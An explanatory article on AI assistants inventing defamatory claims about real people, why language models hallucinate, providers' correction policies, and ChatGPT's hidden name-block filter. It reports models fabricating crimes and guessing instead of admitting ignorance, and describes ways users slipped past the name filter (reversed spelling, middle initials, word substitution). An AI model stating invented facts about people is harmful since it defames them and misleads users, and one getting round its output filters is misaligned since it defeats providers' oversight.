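# Name blocks and other after-the-fact fixes for false claims that AI assistants make about people

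## How assistants come to say false things about people, and where a fix can go

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes make a false and damaging claim about a real person. The person may then send the provider, the company that runs the assistant, a correction request, which is a demand to stop, correct or erase the false statement. To fix an assistant that is already in public use, the provider can block the person's name in the output, instruct or train the model to decline to answer, filter the documents that the model reads before answering, or change the model itself. How well any of these works depends a good deal on how the falsehood arose.

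Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim, has never held public office or been a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and was serving a 21-year sentence. It described the two boys, aged 7 and 10, dead in a pond near their Trondheim home in December 2020. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. The Austrian data-protection group noyb took up his case and reproduced the answer in its *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian regulator.

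Some of the details were right, though. Trondheim is his home town, and he does have three sons. According to the complaint, the age gap in the story was "eerily similar" to the real one, and heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the ages themselves were correct. As heise notes, it remains unclear why the model produced the story. The true details may come from a stray mention of the family in the training text, or they may be luck, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a plausible guess for any Norwegian.

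According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement published with the complaint, ChatGPT stopped producing the murder story after OpenAI updated it to search the web when someone asks who a person is. noyb attributes the change to the search, probably correctly, but the complaint also mentions that a new model arrived at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The old conversation stayed available at its link, and noyb warned that the incorrect data might still be in the system.

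### Why there is no entry to correct

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that continues text. Given some text, the model uses billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training, to compute a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The complaint quotes OpenAI as saying that the model uses what it has learned "to predict the next most likely word".

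During training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. Each passage slightly changes a great many weights, and each weight contributes to many unrelated sentences. Models can reproduce some passages verbatim, but they contain no table row pairing Holmen's name with "convicted" that an engineer could find and overwrite.

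The wording of the answer suggests how such a story can build up. It opened by calling Holmen "a Norwegian individual who gained attention due to a tragic event". Text that explains who someone is usually describes people who are notable in some way, so a model is likely to open like this whoever the person is. After "tragic event", it is likely to continue with a death, and after the death of children, with a trial. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the model doesn't check the result against the facts at any step. This is a reconstruction, since nobody has published a trace of the actual computation, but it fits how these models work.

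It also bears on noyb's warning, because if the model made the story up on the spot, the training data may never have contained it and there may be no false record to delete. heise likewise says that a chatbot can give out false information about a person without that information being stored anywhere. The weights still hold a tendency to continue Holmen's name in a certain way, and that tendency could resurface whenever the search returns nothing useful.

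### Invention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best theoretical account of such errors. Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, meaning no pattern lets anyone work one out from other information. Einstein's appears many times in the training text, other people's appear once, perhaps in an obituary, and most people's never appear. We can learn about the facts that never appear from those that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's first 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, then roughly one in five of the next sightings should be of a species not yet on the list.

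A base model is one that has completed only its first stage of training. It is usually calibrated, which means roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. It will therefore state birthdays of people it has no data on about as often as real text does. For those people it has 365 equally good candidates, so nearly every date it produces will be wrong. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

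The exact version, for birthdays, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where err is the error rate, sr (the "singleton rate") is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model departs from calibration. The bound holds with probability of at least 99%. With a billion examples the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of roughly 19%, less δ. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, restates an earlier form of the result: a calibrated model's rate of false statements is approximately the probability of facts missing from its training data.

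The floor applies only to base models, which limits what it implies about assistants on the market. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything. A provider could in principle train a model to decline in the same way, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a guessed birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" is certain to score nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The habit of guessing was still visible in 2026. On a test of expert knowledge described in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 gave an outright wrong answer, rather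 than abstaining or being partly wrong, on about 86% of the questions it failed to get right. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figure was 36%.

The theorem's other limit is that it concerns how often a model errs, not which false claim it makes. A wrong birthday and a false murder conviction count equally as errors.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about subjects that are rarer in their training data. Most private individuals appear in that data rarely, if at all.

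### Entity confusion

Other false statements begin with something true. In entity confusion, a model attributes true facts about one person or firm to another. In August 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a journalist from Tübingen, as a confessed child abuser, when he had covered the crimes as a court reporter. Brian Hood exposed a bribery scandal connected with Australia's central bank, and a model described him as one of the people convicted in it. Magnussen and Böhme collected these cases in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* and sorted such errors into eight kinds. They class the Bernklau and Hood cases as errors of role, where the event is real but the person's part in it is wrong. Errors of identity are a separate kind, where a model mixes up people with the same or similar names. In one example, two US senators called Grundy are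 merged into a single man with terms a century apart. They class Holmen's story as plain fabrication.

More data about a person does not necessarily stop a model from confusing them with someone else. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them and asked the model to name the other. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, with web search switched off, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2% in the setting that supplied names only. Models made many of the errors even though they answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. The researchers attribute this to very frequent associations, which can outweigh a rarer but decisive detail. For example, a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still lead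 a model to answer Einstein, because the phrase and the name occur together so often.

Something similar could explain Bernklau's case, since his name must have appeared beside many accounts of crimes. If so, web search may be a poor remedy for him, because a search for his name brings up the same articles. Search seems to have worked for Holmen, about whom there was little to find.

### Error rates on questions about people

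Current figures on people in particular are scarce. Magnussen and Böhme found very few documented cases and call for a dedicated benchmark. OpenAI used to report results on an in-house test called PersonQA. According to the blog post *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025), the company reported in April 2025 that its o1 model gave false answers to 16% of the questions, o3 to 33% and o4-mini to 48%. *FactNet* (2026) includes a test of the older GPT-4o on relations involving people and organisations, without any documents to consult. The model was wrong 31.7% of the time and declined to answer only 2.5% of the time.

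Those models are now old, and in the FactNet test they answered from their weights alone. Results are much better with browsing on. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering the first GPT-5 models and their predecessors, shows error rates between about 1% and 6% on FActScore. FActScore checks the individual claims in generated biographies, so its percentages are not comparable with PersonQA's. Its subjects are people with Wikipedia pages, so it is not a good guide to what happens with someone like Holmen.

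*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) comes closer to that. Martin Monperrus is a software researcher who is not widely known, and no one else is known to share his name. He asked dozens of models for his biography and checked the replies himself. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no factual errors. Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made ten or more. The false claims he lists are mundane, such as wrong universities, a doctorate in the wrong year and prizes he never won. One person and one query per model is a tiny sample. The length of the answer also matters, since the shortest reply had no errors and the longest had the most.

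Web search reduces false claims but does not eliminate them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each leading into a longer conversation. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still produced false or unsupported claims in about 30% of cases, against about 60% without search. The questions are deliberately hard and are not about private individuals.

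### From the question to the screen

If a user types Holmen's question today, the provider's software puts a system prompt in front of it before the model processes it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. The provider can add a rule there, such as one telling the model not to accuse private individuals of crimes. The software can also check the question and refuse to pass it to the model.

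The system may then retrieve web pages or documents and give them to the model along with the question. At this stage, the provider can exclude a defamatory page or favour a reliable one. The answer about Holmen seems to have changed because of retrieval, although OpenAI introduced search for everyone, not in response to him.

The model then computes its reply from the system prompt, the question, the retrieved pages and its weights. To fix false claims at this point, the provider alters the weights. It can train the model to decline certain questions. It can also try knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that the model states a different fact, or unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Magnussen and Böhme also list measures taken before training, such as removing names from the training text. These come too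 late for a model already in use but could help its successor.

A provider can put an output filter, a separate program that inspects replies, between the model and the user. A name block is a rule in this filter that stops or withholds a reply when a listed name appears in it. If a reply passes the filter, the provider can only add an on-screen warning that the assistant makes mistakes, or delete the stored conversation afterwards.

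In practice, the model can run without the other layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some safety tests on the model without the classifiers (programs that flag unwanted text) used in production, and others without the standard instructions that all of OpenAI's own products include. Another company can build a product on the same model and write its own instructions, so a fix that exists only in ChatGPT's system prompt would not automatically protect Holmen in that product.

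### Five tests for a fix

1. **Does it stop the claim?** Asking the original question once is not enough, because the software chooses among likely words and the answer can differ each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays in three attempts.

2. **Does it hold under rewording?** An ordinary user may leave out a middle name, write in Norwegian, or start from the other end and ask which Trondheim father killed his sons.

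3. **What harmless answers does it stop?** A harmless request that goes unanswered because of a fix meant for something else is a collateral refusal. Namesakes are the obvious victims, but the person who complained can lose out as well, if the assistant will no longer discuss their work.

4. **How easily is it avoided?** This concerns people who are trying to get round the fix, by misspelling a name, say, or by using another product built on the same model.

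5. **Does it survive a new model version?** A filter or an instruction sits outside the weights, and the provider can carry it over. A change to the weights disappears with them, unless the provider repeats it in the next model or builds on the altered one. Nor does a newer model reliably make fewer errors about a given person: in Monperrus's test GPT-5 made none in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November and GPT-5.2 made none in December. OpenAI now runs a check of roughly this kind. It takes conversations in which users flagged a factual error and measures whether a new model repeats that same error. GPT-6 Astra was "significantly less likely" to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an improvement across many conversations and no guarantee for any one person.

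## What providers offer a person who asks for a correction

Someone in Holmen's position who wants OpenAI to stop a false claim today starts with a web form on the company's Privacy Portal, under the option "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains the procedure. Applicants do not need a ChatGPT account, and a legally authorised representative can apply for them.

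OpenAI asks for the personal details that appear in the answers, links to the chats where they appear, detailed reasons for removal, a contact email and proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID. The links may be the hardest to provide. Holmen had his own conversation to point to, but a person who hears about a false claim from a neighbour or an employer may be unable to make the assistant repeat it, because its answers vary.

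OpenAI then decides the request itself, case by case, weighing the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It lists nine factors, none decisive alone, including the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, the harm it does and whether it came from an official register. The list resembles the one search engines use when Europeans ask them to drop a page from the results for their name. Much of it makes sense only if there is a real record, such as a twenty-year-old conviction that may no longer be relevant. When an assistant has accused someone of a murder that never happened, the decision depends almost entirely on one factor, accuracy.

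To judge whether a claim is accurate, OpenAI relies on the evidence the applicant sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It gives a court decision as an example of an authoritative source that may favour removal. That helps someone ChatGPT describes as convicted even though a court acquitted them, but Holmen has no judgment to send because there was never a case. He would have to prove that something did not happen, perhaps with a clean criminal-record certificate.

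If OpenAI agrees to the request, it commits to keeping the information out of ChatGPT's responses. This does not change web pages or search results, so the person has to contact the companies that run them separately. If OpenAI declines, the person can complain to a data protection authority. OpenAI gives no deadline in the guide and does not explain how it removes information.

It advises applicants to identify the type of data, "a name, email, phone number, or specific URL", so that staff can locate it quickly. A simple program can search a reply for a name or phone number, and it can leave a given web address out of retrieval. The claim that a man killed his sons is much harder to search for, because a model can word it in many ways. The procedure therefore seems better suited to true private details than to false accusations.

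### The wrong date of birth

ChatGPT gave three different wrong birthdays for Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, according to CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations*. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, a much smaller fix than Holmen needed, and OpenAI refused.

On 29 April 2024 noyb took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority. noyb's announcement of the complaint, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), described the complainant only as a public figure. Schrems confirmed to Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, that he was the complainant.

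The complaint relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (the "right to rectification"), and Article 15 lets them see what data a company holds on them and where it came from. Schrems had also made an access request, and noyb alleged that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data it processed on him, its sources or its recipients. The group asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

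According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct Schrems's birthday. It could filter or block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but "not without preventing ChatGPT from filtering all information about the complainant". The wording is garbled, but it fairly clearly means that OpenAI could not block the birthday without blocking everything else about him. CPO Magazine also understood the offer as a filter or block on queries involving the person. Schrems campaigns in public for a living, so losing every mention in ChatGPT would probably harm him more than a wrong birthday.

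This account comes from Schrems's side, and OpenAI had not answered Meyer's request for comment before he published. Meyer still thought the technical claim "sounds about right", because information cannot simply be removed from a trained model.

It is also plausible for a filter that only matches text. ChatGPT gave different wrong dates, so OpenAI could not have solved the problem by blocking one. A filter that stopped every date near Schrems's name would also stop the dates of his court cases and of noyb's founding. It could still miss his birthday if a user asked when he was born and the model replied with only a date. An instruction not to state his birthday might have been narrower, but nothing in noyb's account suggests that OpenAI offered one.

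Before Schrems, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed a similar complaint in Poland in August 2023, after ChatGPT had written a biography of him full of errors. OpenAI refused to correct those errors too, according to CPO Magazine, and the Polish authority opened an investigation. When noyb filed Holmen's complaint in March 2025, noyb still described blocking on certain prompts as all that OpenAI had offered Schrems. These cases involve people who know data protection law well and went public after a refusal. If OpenAI quietly corrected other people's birthdays, those people would have had no reason to complain and would be missing from these cases.

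OpenAI now tells people in its guide that they may be able to stop "certain personal information" about them from appearing, which is close to what it told Schrems it could not do. OpenAI may have found a more precise method since 2024, or it may have described the same block in friendlier terms. The wording alone is not enough to tell which.

### What the policies promise

Europe and more than 120 other jurisdictions have data protection laws, so every large provider needs some answer for people like Schrems. Four companies' policies expressly address false personal information in an assistant's answers: OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, and the European privacy addendum (2025) from xAI, which makes the assistant Grok. None of the four companies promises to correct the information.

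| Provider | What it offers | Decisive words | Where to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To consider a request for "correction or removal" | "the technical capabilities of our models" | Privacy Portal or email |
| Google | A route for people whose local law gives them a right to correction | "you may have the right" | Help Centre, or "Report legal issue" below the answer |
| Anthropic | An attempt at correction | "reasonable effort", but "it may not always be possible" | Email or contact form |
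| xAI | An attempt at correction | "reasonable efforts", but "it may not be feasible" | Privacy portal, open to non-users |

OpenAI makes the weakest commitment on correction, promising only to consider the request. Its policy lets people ask for a correction, but the option in its portal is for removal. *Privacy designed with intelligence*, OpenAI's overview of its safeguards, also mentions only "removal of verifiable personal data from model outputs". Someone who wants ChatGPT to give their correct birthday can probably hope only that it will stop giving a wrong one.

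The technical caveats date back years. In 2023 The Decoder reported that an earlier OpenAI form warned that a request "does not guarantee" removal from ChatGPT's outputs. By the time of the Schrems complaint, OpenAI's policy offered corrections but made an exception for "technical complexities", as CPO Magazine noted. The 2026 policy drops that phrase, but its reference to "the technical capabilities of our models" leaves the company as much room to refuse. Anthropic and xAI still cite technical complexity, in nearly identical sentences. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded Anthropic's clause in May 2026, and its *Correction of inaccurate output on request* records the equivalent in xAI's main policy, which applies beyond Europe.

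Google attaches no such caveat, but it does not commit itself to any effort either. It tells users that under certain laws, including the GDPR, they may ask for inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses "to be corrected", and explains where to send the request. How useful this is depends on what the law requires of Google and whether Google can do it. Google's reporting option conveniently lets a person start a request from the false answer itself, but this does not help someone who has only heard about the answer.

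OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) has the same clause on false statements as its European policy, so Americans can send the same correction request as Europeans. Americans may have less legal recourse if OpenAI refuses, since under the policy their statutory rights depend on where they live.

The companies are more specific about procedure than about results. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic answers GDPR requests within a calendar month but can take two more months if a request is complex. The January version had no such timetable, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas. Appeals against a refusal go to Anthropic itself. To confirm who is asking, Anthropic may ask for information such as an email address or billing details. This works for customers, but someone who has never used Claude has no billing details to match. Anthropic does have a separate privacy policy for non-users.

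A larger gap in these policies concerns business customers. OpenAI excludes content that it processes for them, including those who build their own products on its models, and Anthropic refers people in such cases to the business customer. If a recruitment firm's chatbot, built on Claude, described Holmen as a murderer, he would have to ask that firm for a correction, and then ask any other firm whose chatbot made the same claim.

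### How often requests succeed

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how providers respond to correction requests, so the only figures come from the companies. Such a test would send each provider the same requests for a group of people about whom assistants make false claims. It would also ask the assistants the original questions, in several wordings, before and after the provider replies.

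OpenAI's figures for correction requests look excellent at first sight. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 requests worldwide in 2024, the year of the Schrems complaint. OpenAI completed 75,560 of them in whole or in part, almost 99%, and took less than 72 hours on average.

It is very unlikely that most of these requests are about false answers. OpenAI does not separate those from requests to correct a customer's own account details, such as a misspelt name or an old email address, but it counts requests from "users" and gives failure to verify an account as an example of why it might deny one. OpenAI would also struggle to weigh nine factors in a careful review of disputed facts within three days, tens of thousands of times a year. It is impossible to tell from the figures how many people complained about something ChatGPT had made up, or how many of them got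 what they wanted.

xAI now trades as SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). For 2025, SpaceXSI reports no correction requests at all, against 65 requests for deletion. It counts only people who contacted its privacy team and identified themselves as Californians, so the zero says little about how often Grok is wrong about people. It may mean that hardly anyone knows they can ask.

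### From refusal to the withdrawal of a model

The known outcomes vary. Schrems and Olejnik were refused. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who sued Google in October 2025, says its models kept making false claims about him after he sent the company notices. OpenAI appears to have responded to Brian Hood's demand with a name block. The murder story about Holmen disappeared with a general update to ChatGPT.

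Google made the coarsest response so far, after a complaint about Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 30 October 2025. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had produced a story of sexual misconduct involving a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Nobody had made such an accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to supposed news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn told Google to "shut it down until you can control it".

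Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said on X that non-developers had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions, and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". The statement did not address Blackburn's allegations, but the timing leaves little doubt that her letter prompted the decision.

Reports that Google "pulled" Gemma are correct only for AI Studio, where people who used it for translation or summaries lost access too. Google kept the model available to developers through its programming interface, and people who had already downloaded the weights kept their copies. Google announced no change to the model itself, so a developer could still ask it the question about Blackburn and might well get the same kind of answer.

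## Blocking a name in the assistant's output

A name block is much narrower than Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio. The model stays available, and most users never notice the block.

OpenAI built a name block into ChatGPT in 2023 without announcing it. The block became widely known in late November 2024, when Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT failed whenever it had to write "David Mayer". Within days, people had found the same fault with five other names: Brian Hood, an Australian whistleblower; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC; and Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer and regulator.

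### How the block works

OpenAI has not published the program, but its behaviour is simple enough to reconstruct:

1. The model computes the next piece of the reply, and the software adds it to the text so far.
2. A separate program compares the text so far with a list of names.
3. If it finds no listed name, the new piece goes to the user's screen and the model computes the next one.
4. If it finds a listed name, it halts the reply and puts a fixed error message on the screen. ChatGPT's was "I'm unable to produce a response".

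Suppose "Brian Hood" is on the list and a user asks who was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, in 2023.

| New piece | Reply so far | Listed name? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The | No | The piece appears |
| mayor | The mayor | No | The piece appears |
| was | The mayor was | No | The piece appears |
| Brian | The mayor was Brian | No | The piece appears |
| Hood | The mayor was Brian Hood | Yes | The reply stops and the error appears |

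The program has to check the accumulated text, because neither "Brian" nor "Hood" is on the list by itself, and a model may well produce a rarer name like Zittrain in several fragments. When the last fragment completes the match, the first half of the name may already be on the screen. The provider can hold back each piece until the program has checked it, which slows down every reply even though only a handful of names are blocked, or it can show the text immediately and remove it if a match appears.

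ChatGPT seems to have done the latter. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), it stopped partway through its answer and deleted everything it had written. Zittrain described his own case in an essay for The Atlantic, which his research centre at Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center, reprinted in its *2024-2025 Update* (2025). Sometimes ChatGPT stopped just before his name, and sometimes it produced a couple of syllables first. This is roughly what one would expect if the check ran alongside the display, sometimes slightly ahead of it and sometimes slightly behind.

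After the error, users could not type another message. Entrepreneur reported that they could only ask ChatGPT to regenerate the reply, which produced the same error.

The program blocks the reply in the example even though it is true. It looks only for the letters of the name and ignores the rest of the sentence, so it blocks "Brian Hood exposed the bribery" as well as "Brian Hood went to prison for bribery". This method appeals to the provider because nearly every version of a false accusation includes the person's name, and adding a name to a list takes almost no work. However, it harms people who share the name and anyone who wanted true information.

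### Evidence that the filter sat outside the model

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface or in the Playground, a test site for developers. In a short note on the article, with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) also described the problem as limited to the consumer apps. If training had left the models unable to write these names, developers would probably have run into the problem too. But a provider can run slightly different versions of a model in different products, so this evidence would not be conclusive without the other signs.

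Something other than the model evidently caused the mid-reply error. A model that has learned to decline usually does so at the start of its answer, in words that vary, and the conversation can continue afterwards. ChatGPT began a normal answer and broke off when it reached the name, sometimes in the middle of a word.

Users also found that the exact letters in the reply mattered more than the person being discussed. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left. ChatGPT produced the error, even though the name in its normal spelling would have appeared only in the answer. Zittrain found that ChatGPT could discuss him if it included his middle initial, or if he asked it to write "banana" in place of his name. A model that had learned to avoid discussing Zittrain would likely have stopped in those cases too.

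OpenAI also unblocked one name quickly. The first Reddit post about David Mayer dates from 26 November 2024, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* notes that the block on him was gone by the following Monday, 2 December. The other five names still caused the error. Deleting an entry from a list would have this effect. Retraining the model to write his name would take longer and would be unlikely to change only that one.

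Mark Walters, an American radio host, is an exception. He sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him, and he lost in May 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025). When Ars Technica tried his name in December 2024, ChatGPT wrote it without difficulty. If the errors had come from something the model learned in training, such as a link between certain names and defamation claims against OpenAI, his name should have triggered them too. This is fairly weak evidence about where the filter sat. It is better evidence of how OpenAI chose names for the list, since it rules out any simple rule such as blocking everyone who sues.

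Zittrain's essay comes closest to a confirmation. People he knew at OpenAI told him that ChatGPT treated "a tiny number of names" this way, either because of privacy requests or to avoid persistent hallucinations (made-up claims). Zittrain adds that the errors came from a patch made in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular, and that the patch was still largely unchanged. OpenAI told him that something more refined was on its to-do list.

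After OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer, a reporter asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say the name. It replied that it wasn't sure and that it could normally mention any name, according to the New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* If the list of blocked names was in another program, this reply is unsurprising, because the model had no information about the list. That is also a reason for caution about a claim by the cartoonist Ted Rall, who wrote in a 2025 column carried by ArcaMax that ChatGPT refused to say his name too. Rall quoted a conversation in which the chatbot called his supposed erasure "deeply troubling", but it was responding to a colleague's account of what had happened, so its agreement is no evidence that a block existed.

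### Brian Hood and the lawsuit that never was

Hood was probably the first person on the list. In 2005, as chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials, and he reported it. ChatGPT said that he had been found guilty and had spent 30 months in jail. Hood told The Courier, a newspaper in his region, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct.

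Published accounts of how Hood responded contradict one another. The headline of Panichi (2024) is *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, and the article refers to a landmark lawsuit. Willison writes that Hood settled out of court, and the Courier reports that he dropped a lawsuit. Hood told the Sydney Morning Herald, "I did not launch court action", in comments that Gizmodo Australia reprinted in February 2024.

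Hood was in the best position to know, and the rest of the record fits his version. His lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal complaint that comes before a defamation suit in Australia, though he said it was hard to work out which company to write to. OpenAI ignored the letter at first. After several reminders it answered aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website about ChatGPT's accuracy. Hood meanwhile took the story to the press. By 5 April 2023 it had reached Fortune, where *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) described a possible first defamation case against a chatbot. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT, and Hood dropped the matter.

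Hood threatened to sue, got a fix and never filed a claim. "Dropped" is accurate if it refers to the threat. "Settled" is also defensible, since Hood's lawyer confirmed to Panichi that OpenAI had agreed to remove the false content, but there was no lawsuit to settle.

Hood told The Courier that he stopped because a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. The fix had also reduced the damages he could expect. Derek Wilding, who co-directs a media research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in *Test case tanks* that Hood would also have had to prove that the false answer had reached more people than the user who first saw it.

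The date of the fix is reasonably clear. Ars Technica puts it in April 2023, within the 28 days Hood had given OpenAI. Techdirt recalls that a reader reported, about a month after Hood's threat, that the name "Brian Hood" broke ChatGPT. Both fit Zittrain's account of a patch in early 2023. The end of the dispute became public only in February 2024, which may be why some reports make it look like a new settlement.

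By Hood's account, after OpenAI's fix the newer version of ChatGPT described his role correctly, while the older one returned an error when someone asked about his past. At the time, the free service ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid one on GPT-4, so free users would have seen the error.

In December 2024, however, long after GPT-4 had come out, the name "Brian Hood" still stopped ChatGPT from responding. The block had outlasted the model that made the false claim. A provider would want that if the underlying problem persisted. But if Hood was right that the newer model described his story correctly, OpenAI was now withholding a correct account of a man who had exposed a crime.

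### The other five names

OpenAI has refused to discuss individual cases except Zittrain's and, in part, Mayer's. The reasons given for the other blocks are inferences, some much better supported than others.

**Jonathan Turley** is a law professor at George Washington University and a Fox News commentator. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) reported that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. According to *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024), ChatGPT said the harassment happened on a 2018 trip to Alaska with law students and that he was on the Georgetown faculty at the time. There was no such trip, and he has never taught at Georgetown. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeated the accusation when the Post looked into it, so a newer model did not help him as it seems to have helped Hood.

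Turley did not sue, and he says that OpenAI never contacted him. His public complaint probably put him on the list, as most people assume. He guesses that a block is the company's default response to a potentially expensive error. He does not think that OpenAI was retaliating against him for criticizing Bill Gates and Microsoft, which was then a major shareholder in OpenAI.

**Jonathan Zittrain**, a Harvard professor who has written about the "right to be forgotten", had made no complaint. He seemed at first to be an exception, and people looked for other reasons his name was blocked. Techdirt wondered whether his forthcoming book on AI agents had something to do with it. 404 Media noticed that the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI cited work by both him and Turley, but found that the names of other writers cited there worked normally. Ars Technica concluded that the names other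 than Hood's were probably on the list because of complaints.

All of this was wrong in Zittrain's case, at least. The company had apparently spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and added his to the list because of something the checker saw ChatGPT invent about him. The company didn't tell him, but his students pointed it out at least a year before the story broke. His case also slightly weakens the inference about Turley, who is a law professor too and could have been included in the same spot check.

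Of the people on the list, Guido Scorza came closest to explaining his own block, and he did so before the list became news. According to Techdirt, he posted on X in 2023 about how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Zittrain also says Scorza publicised his requests that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from using his personal information. The Wall Street Journal reports that he regularly tests data protection rules on himself. None of these accounts mentions a false claim about him, so his block may have had nothing to do with accuracy.

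Scorza also sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, which had temporarily restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Its later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists its conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to give people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, a tool for objecting to the use of their data and a way to get false data corrected or, where that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI replied on 28 April 2023 that it had set up a form for objection and erasure. It said that it was still looking into correction and that people could write in.

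This timing may explain much about the list, because OpenAI had about three weeks to offer Italians a way to be removed from ChatGPT's answers, and it could block a name immediately. No published account directly connects the order to the patch, but both date from the same few months.

The block on **David Faber's** name remains unexplained. Turley suggests that ChatGPT had told false stories about everyone on the list, but he gives no example involving Faber. Techdirt suggests a GDPR request as a possible reason but says this is a guess.

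David Mayer attracted most of the speculation because many people have that name. Some Reddit users settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he told the Guardian that he had not asked for anything, and ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild". A better candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. A Chechen militant on a terrorist watch list had used the historian's name as an alias, and the historian had spent his last years dealing with blocked payments and disrupted travel.

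OpenAI would not say whether the block was connected to the professor. It first issued a general statement that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It then told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". It told the New York Times that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection.

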